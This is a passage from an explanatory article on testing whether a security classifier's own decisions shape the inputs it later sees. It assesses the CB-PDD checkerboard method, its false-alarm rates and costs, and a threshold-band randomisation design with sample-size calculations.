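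CB-PDD detected strong feedback reliably, and longer trials helped by giving the feedback more time to build up. Sudden independent changes caused few false detections, but when they occurred more often than the swaps, they made real feedback harder to detect. Gradual change had little effect on detection in the tests, but it can still mislead, for example if a cluster happens to move from one band to the other during a trial.

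ADWIN, a standard drift alarm, did better than CB-PDD when the only change was feedback from a classifier that used a simple cutoff. But ADWIN also responds to independent change and cannot distinguish it from feedback.

The main tests used self-reinforcing feedback, as when approving certain loans attracts more applications like them. Evasion usually produces self-defeating feedback, because the kinds of attack that the detector flags become rarer. The appendix covers self-defeating feedback, as well as a case where feedback is self-reinforcing but only one class reacts. Feedback strength is the change in a cluster's weight after each relevant prediction, with starting weights between 0 and 1.

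| Feedback strength | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected, self-defeating feedback | 10% | 4% | 50% | 100% | 94% |
| Detected, only one class reacts | 10% | 10% | 72% | 94% | 96% |

CB-PDD therefore works for self-defeating feedback when the feedback is strong, but not when it is weak. At a strength of 0.0001, it raised fewer alarms than it did without feedback. It is also unclear which of these strengths resembles the behavior of real attackers. The simulation makes existing clusters rarer but never adds a new kind of input, so it resembles attackers abandoning a method more than attackers rewriting their messages.

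The detections in the no-feedback column are false. Across all the experiments, false detections occurred in 0% to 20% of runs, which Gower-Winter and colleagues consider low. But two tests at a 1% significance level, one for each class, should give a false detection in at most about 2% of runs, and a rate of 10% is five times that. A detection is therefore weaker evidence than its p-value suggests.

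Rare attacks are a bigger obstacle. With simulated feedback, CB-PDD did very well on water-quality and loan data but failed at every feedback strength on a credit card dataset with 0.172% fraud. About five in six windows of 100 payments from such data contain no fraud, so there is hardly any fraud density to compare.

The test also has to come early. Detection dropped from 100% to 58% when a working classifier handled a quarter of the inputs and the checkerboard the rest, and to 4% when the classifier handled half. The simulated inputs had quickly settled into a state that suited the classifier, leaving little change to detect. Attackers may have reached a similar state with a detector that has been live for two years.

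Gower-Winter and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires deliberate misclassification and may be unethical or infeasible in some settings. In a security setting, the checkerboard lets through half of all attacks and blocks half of all legitimate inputs over a full cycle of swaps. In a month with a million inputs and 1% prevalence, that means 5,000 missed attacks and 495,000 wrongly blocked inputs. Even if the team used the checkerboard for only 1% of traffic, it would wrongly block 4,950 inputs a month, five times as many as the detector in the earlier example. CB-PDD also detected feedback in only 2% of runs when 99% of inputs went to a working classifier.

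### Randomising close to the threshold

In *Actions Have Consequences*, two of the same researchers later studied a simpler test, which assigns predictions by coin flip and compares what happens in the two groups (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026). They study predictions that change the outcome they predict, as when a refused loan pushes a firm into bankruptcy. Their question differs from the one here, because flagging an email doesn't turn it into spam. But their calculation of how many cases the test needs applies to any yes-or-no outcome, including whether an account's next attack gets past a frozen model.

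If the shares with that outcome are α₀ and α₁ and s is their sum, the number of cases needed in each group at the 5% level is

N = 3.841 × (2s − s²) / [2(α₀ − α₁)²].

Suppose the next attack gets through for 20% of accounts without enforcement and 30% with it. The formula gives 144 accounts per group, or about 3,200 if the rate with enforcement is 22% instead. These are minimums because they put the expected result exactly at the limit of significance, so a team would miss a real difference about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five takes about twice as many accounts, and more if the accounts belong to clusters. Gower-Winter and Krempl call the effects that a given budget can't detect a "region of indistinguishability".

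A security team can reduce the harm by randomising only inputs that score just above the threshold, where the detector is least certain. Suppose 1,000 inputs a month score in that band and half are malicious. Blocking each with a probability of one half lets through about 250 attacks and avoids blocking about 250 legitimate inputs. The team can then audit later inputs from the blocked and unblocked accounts and compare the frozen model's recall on the two groups. Because chance decides who gets blocked, the comparison stays fair even if attackers aim for particular scores. The team would still have to randomise linked accounts together, and the result would apply only to attackers whose inputs score in that band.
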